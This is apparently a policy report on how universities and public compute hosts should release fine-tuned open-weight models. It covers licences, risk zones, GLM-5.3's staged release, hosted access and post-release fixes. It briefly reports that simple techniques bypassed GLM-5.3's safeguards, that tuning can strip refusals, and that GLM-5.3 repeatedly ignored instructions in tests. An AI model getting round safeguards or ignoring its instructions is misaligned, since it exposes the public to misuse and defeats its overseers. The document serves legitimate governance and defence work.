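Releasing only an adapter offers some protection if access to the base model is restricted, since only people who have the base model can use the adapter. An adapter is also practical for harmless projects because, if the team finds a fault, users are more likely to download a small replacement file than a whole new model.

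### What a licence can do

A team can publish weights under a licence that forbids harmful uses, but the licence restrains only people willing to obey it, and someone planning to break into a hospital's computers is already willing to break more serious laws.

Enforcement is also doubtful for reasons beyond the copyright question raised earlier. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) cites an argument that developers cannot sue people who received the model from another user. As of *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), courts had not yet tested these restrictions. Tse and colleagues add that the restrictions often disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads the new version.

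Licences influence companies, which have more to lose from a lawsuit. They can also give a website grounds to remove a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down a fine-tuned model connected with Xi Jinping's singing voice. Hugging Face staff said people were using the model for political purposes, which the licence of one of its components did not allow.

### BLOOM and Apertus

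More than 1,000 volunteer researchers in the BigScience project built BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on the French public cluster Jean Zay. They released the weights free of charge under a licence with 13 restrictions on use, according to *BLOOM* (2022). The team based these restrictions on the project's ethical charter and on the model card, which described the model's intended uses and limitations. The code had a separate Apache 2.0 licence.

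*Stronger Together* (2023) explains that anyone who shares a model derived from BLOOM must apply at least the same restrictions to it. A university that fine-tuned BLOOM therefore could not publish the result under a plain Apache licence, regardless of what its own cluster's rules said about openness.

Other projects adopted the idea, including BigCode, which builds models for programming. It kept the use restrictions and added a duty to document changes. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), anyone who shares a modified version must supply a model card at least as good as the original. This duty is more useful to a host than most of the restrictions, because anyone can check whether a model has a decent card.

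Restricted licences did not become the norm, however. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that only 0.54% of Hugging Face's model repositories used a licence like BLOOM's in late September 2022. In 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found permissive licences on 61.4% of the 500 top models it examined. Some developers have switched between the two types. The image generator Stable Diffusion went from a restricted licence to an open one and back again, and DeepSeek restricted use of its V3 model but not of R1.

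Apertus, the Swiss model trained on the Alps supercomputer, is a better example of why public projects release weights. The Estonian team could not have adapted it if only a hosted chatbot or a paper had been available. But the Estonians started from a version without instruction training, and any team that does this has to teach the model how to behave as an assistant, including when to refuse. A university that publishes a version without instruction training should state that prominently.

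### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

BLOOM's developers chose their terms before open models had serious hacking skills. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, sorts open models with abilities near the current frontier into three zones.

| Zone | Remaining risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone modifies the model maliciously | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
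| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra safeguards | Release in stages, to approved people or through a hosted service |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and reassess the model |

A model that is safe only because it refuses harmful requests does not qualify for the green zone, since users can remove the refusals.

The developer assigns a zone by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile tuning and how well society could cope. The framework has no formula for combining these, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. Under the framework, the limits should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because the developer cannot add controls to an open model later.

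The framework also includes marginal risk, which depends on how each model compares with what people can already get. For example, a model that equals the best closed models needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that most current evaluations do not make such comparisons systematically.

For a host, the best open models are a better yardstick than closed ones, whose providers can ban attackers.

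### GLM-5.3's staged release

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of a careful release. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

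The licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual turnover above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. The requirement therefore applies to a few very large companies, but not to criminal gangs.

The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training changed the weights, so people who run the model themselves can leave out the screening and monitoring. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what these people did with the model.

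After GLM-5.3's release, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards. They report that the same attacks failed against their own company's protected models. In October, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

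Tse and colleagues say that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their source is the company's 14 August statement, which came out two weeks before the weights and so cannot show what those evaluations found.

The delay probably did some good, because defenders could start looking for flaws before attackers had the model. But two weeks is a short time to find flaws, fix them and get users to install the fixes. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview in limited release for months, and Fasano and colleagues say trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A staged release is most useful if the developer decides beforehand what has to happen before the next stage, such as fixing a certain share of the known flaws.

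### What carries over to a university

A university that has tuned GLM-5.3 can decide only whether to release its own changes, because the original is already available. It should therefore ask how much those changes add to what the original and the best other open models can already do.

That difference can be large. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from later training. On a test of 869 attack-building tasks with a six-hour limit, the score rose from 39 to 130. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, dates GLM-5.2's release to 16 June, two months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai has far more resources than a typical research group and deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks. Even so, Z.ai says the model's skill grew faster than expected, so a university that trains a strong model to write software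 should also test its hacking skills.

The framework's account of who might misuse a model also applies to universities. It distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. Ordinary users cannot do difficult tuning, but they can download a model that a professional team has tuned. A university that releases a tuned model may therefore help people who could never have tuned it themselves, even if a well-funded attacker could easily have done so.

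The three zones can easily be adapted to tuned models. A model is green if its tests show no important increase in hazardous ability over the best open models. It is yellow if it is clearly better at a hazardous task, and red if it could materially help someone make a weapon capable of causing mass casualties. The Welsh model would be green, and the virology assistant from the earlier examples would probably be yellow.

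Tse and colleagues say that organisations that adapt models need internal processes, but that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes. A host and a university should therefore agree in writing who decides on release and who handles complaints afterwards.

### Letting the public facility host the model

A yellow model needs somewhere to run, and the hosting platform that Heim and Anderljung proposed for the NAIRR would suit it.

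Researchers could spend their computing allocations on the platform. Most models would be easy to use, but those with high potential for misuse would require an application, and the facility could limit what users asked or changed. It would also monitor use for suspicious activity. Heim and Anderljung recommended starting with academics' own models, because academics would be more willing than companies to share theirs.

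They also suggested that the NAIRR could expect models trained on its machines to be available through the platform. A host that adopted this idea could count hosted access as meeting the duty to publish.

The computing is affordable. GLM-5.3 needs at least two Isambard-AI nodes, which have eight GPUs in total. Running them for a year would use about 70,000 GPU-hours, or 0.15% of the machine's capacity, and cost $123,000 at $1.75 per GPU-hour. An 8-billion-parameter model would fit on one GPU and cost about $15,000 a year.

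Keeping the service going is harder, because users may depend on the model for years after the research grant ends. An academic at the University of Virginia, writing in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, worries about this long-term cost and about researchers' careers. Promotion committees have only recently begun to value open software and weights, and most would not give the same credit for managed access. A host could help by giving each model a permanent reference that researchers can cite, publishing its usage figures and setting a date to review, release or retire it.

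### An exception to the duty to publish

A host can add an exception for dangerous weights to its duty to share results, although it may need its funder's agreement.

If publishing a model's weights would materially help someone cause serious harm, the director may exempt the weights from any duty to share results. The team must still publish its findings, except for details that would help someone recreate the danger. The project leader may ask for an exemption, or we may propose one. Before deciding, the director will take advice from the two reviewers. They will consider tests of the base and tuned models, a comparison with the best models anyone can download, and the reasons why a more open form of release would not be safe enough. The exemption lasts for up to six months, and the director may renew it after a new comparison. Otherwise, the normal duty to share applies again. The project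 leader, or a researcher whom we have refused access, may appeal to an independent expert, who will decide within 20 working days. Nobody may release the weights while an appeal is pending.

The requirement for evidence prevents a nervous official from suppressing a harmless model, or a team from calling its model dangerous in order to keep a commercial advantage.

The exception lasts six months, which is short enough to keep up with the field. If the best open models match the tuned model by then, withholding it no longer protects anyone. The director may have to renew the exception many times for a model that could help with biological weapons, but will at least review the evidence again each time.

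The rules ban release during an appeal because a wrongful delay of a few weeks does much less damage than a wrongful release. The deadline keeps the host from using the appeal to delay publication indefinitely.

### The software-repair model under two test results

Suppose the team that wanted to tune GLM-5.3 to find and repair software flaws has finished training it. The team gives the original and tuned models 400 attempts each at building a working attack on a known flaw. The original succeeds 48 times, or 12%. Before the test, the reviewers agreed to allow full release if the results could rule out an increase of more than 6 percentage points. These test results are invented.

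In the first case, the tuned model succeeds 52 times, or 13%. By the formula in the previous section, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −3.6 to 5.6 points, just inside the limit. The model also repairs 60% of the flaws in a separate test, up from 40%. The reviewers approve releasing the full weights because the model is much better at repairs but not much better at attacks than the model attackers already have. Since it also finds more flaws than before, maintainers get it a month early so they can repair their programs first.

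In the second case, the tuned model succeeds 96 times, or 24%, and the interval for the increase runs from about 6.7 to 17.3 points. No other open model does as well. Full release would give attackers a considerably better tool. Publishing only the adapter would do the same, because GLM-5.3 is public and attackers could apply the adapter to it. Under the assumption used earlier, a gated release to 200 maintainers would probably leak within a year.

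The reviewers choose a hosted service. Maintainers prove that they are responsible for a program, submit its code and receive proposed fixes. The service does not return working attacks, and it limits the number of requests so that users cannot easily train a copy of the model on its answers. Six months of computing costs about $61,000. The team publishes its paper and test scores but withholds the weights and the examples that improved the model's attacks.

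After six months, the host repeats the comparison. If an open model from another developer now succeeds about 24% of the time, the host lets the exception lapse and the team publishes its weights. If none comes close to that rate, the director can renew the exception.

### The model card and the base model's developer

Every release needs a model card, a short document that describes the model and its limits. The developer's card for the base model is not enough, because the tuned model behaves differently. The new card should give the exact base version, the training data, the purpose of the training, the test results before and after tuning, the licence and an address for reporting faults. It should also link to any separate usage policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that Qwen's cards do not mention the company's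 policy, so even a careful reader could miss that it exists.

Tse and colleagues recommend stating whether a model reasons at length before it answers, and whether any safety monitoring covers that reasoning or only the final answer. A university that publishes weights without a monitoring system should say so.

The most useful sentences are often about what the team did not test. The Welsh team could write:

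> This model refused all 300 harmful requests in our Welsh test, but its true failure rate could be as high as about 1%. We tested it only in Welsh and English, without web search. Further training may weaken its refusals.

The team should also contact the base model's developer if it discovers a serious problem that probably affects other users. Examples include refusals that disappear after a little harmless training and a hazardous skill that the developer's tests missed. The developer cannot repair copies that people already have, but it can warn users and correct its next model. Reporting the problem matters even more when a developer builds several releases on one base, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

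A private notice 30 days before publication would usually give the developer time to respond. The developer should not have a veto, because it may have commercial reasons to keep the problem quiet. If the problem could help attackers, the team should tell a state institute at the same time.

### When a fault appears after release

What the team can do after release depends on how it released the model. It can correct or switch off a hosted model the same day. After a gated release, it can ask every recipient to delete their copy, but it cannot be sure they did. After a full release, it may not know who has the model. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3, for example, shows 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

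If a harmless model turns out to have lost some of its refusals, the team should publish a corrected version, mark the old one as withdrawn and explain the fault on the model card. Downstream developers have to install the correction themselves, and Tse and colleagues warn that some never will. The team should therefore also write to the people who have published versions of its model.

If the team discovers that a released model has a hazardous skill, it should first remove the files and ask Hugging Face and other websites to remove copies, then tell the host, the funder and a state institute. The public notice should be vague about the skill at first, because attackers could use a precise description to work out which old copy to look for. If the model is good at attacking particular software, its maintainers need the details privately and at once.

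Finding the copies is difficult. Tse and colleagues describe methods for identifying a variant's base model and for marking weights so that they stay recognisable after changes. Someone can defeat both with some effort, but the methods would still help the team find copies that nobody had tried to disguise.

Some faults create legal problems rather than safety risks. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that a model may breach a licence or privacy law by reproducing parts of its training data, or may have been built on an improperly licensed model. The team should withdraw the weights while the university's lawyers investigate, and retrain without the disputed data if necessary. It can also release the next version under stricter terms, but the old terms will usually still apply to copies people already have.
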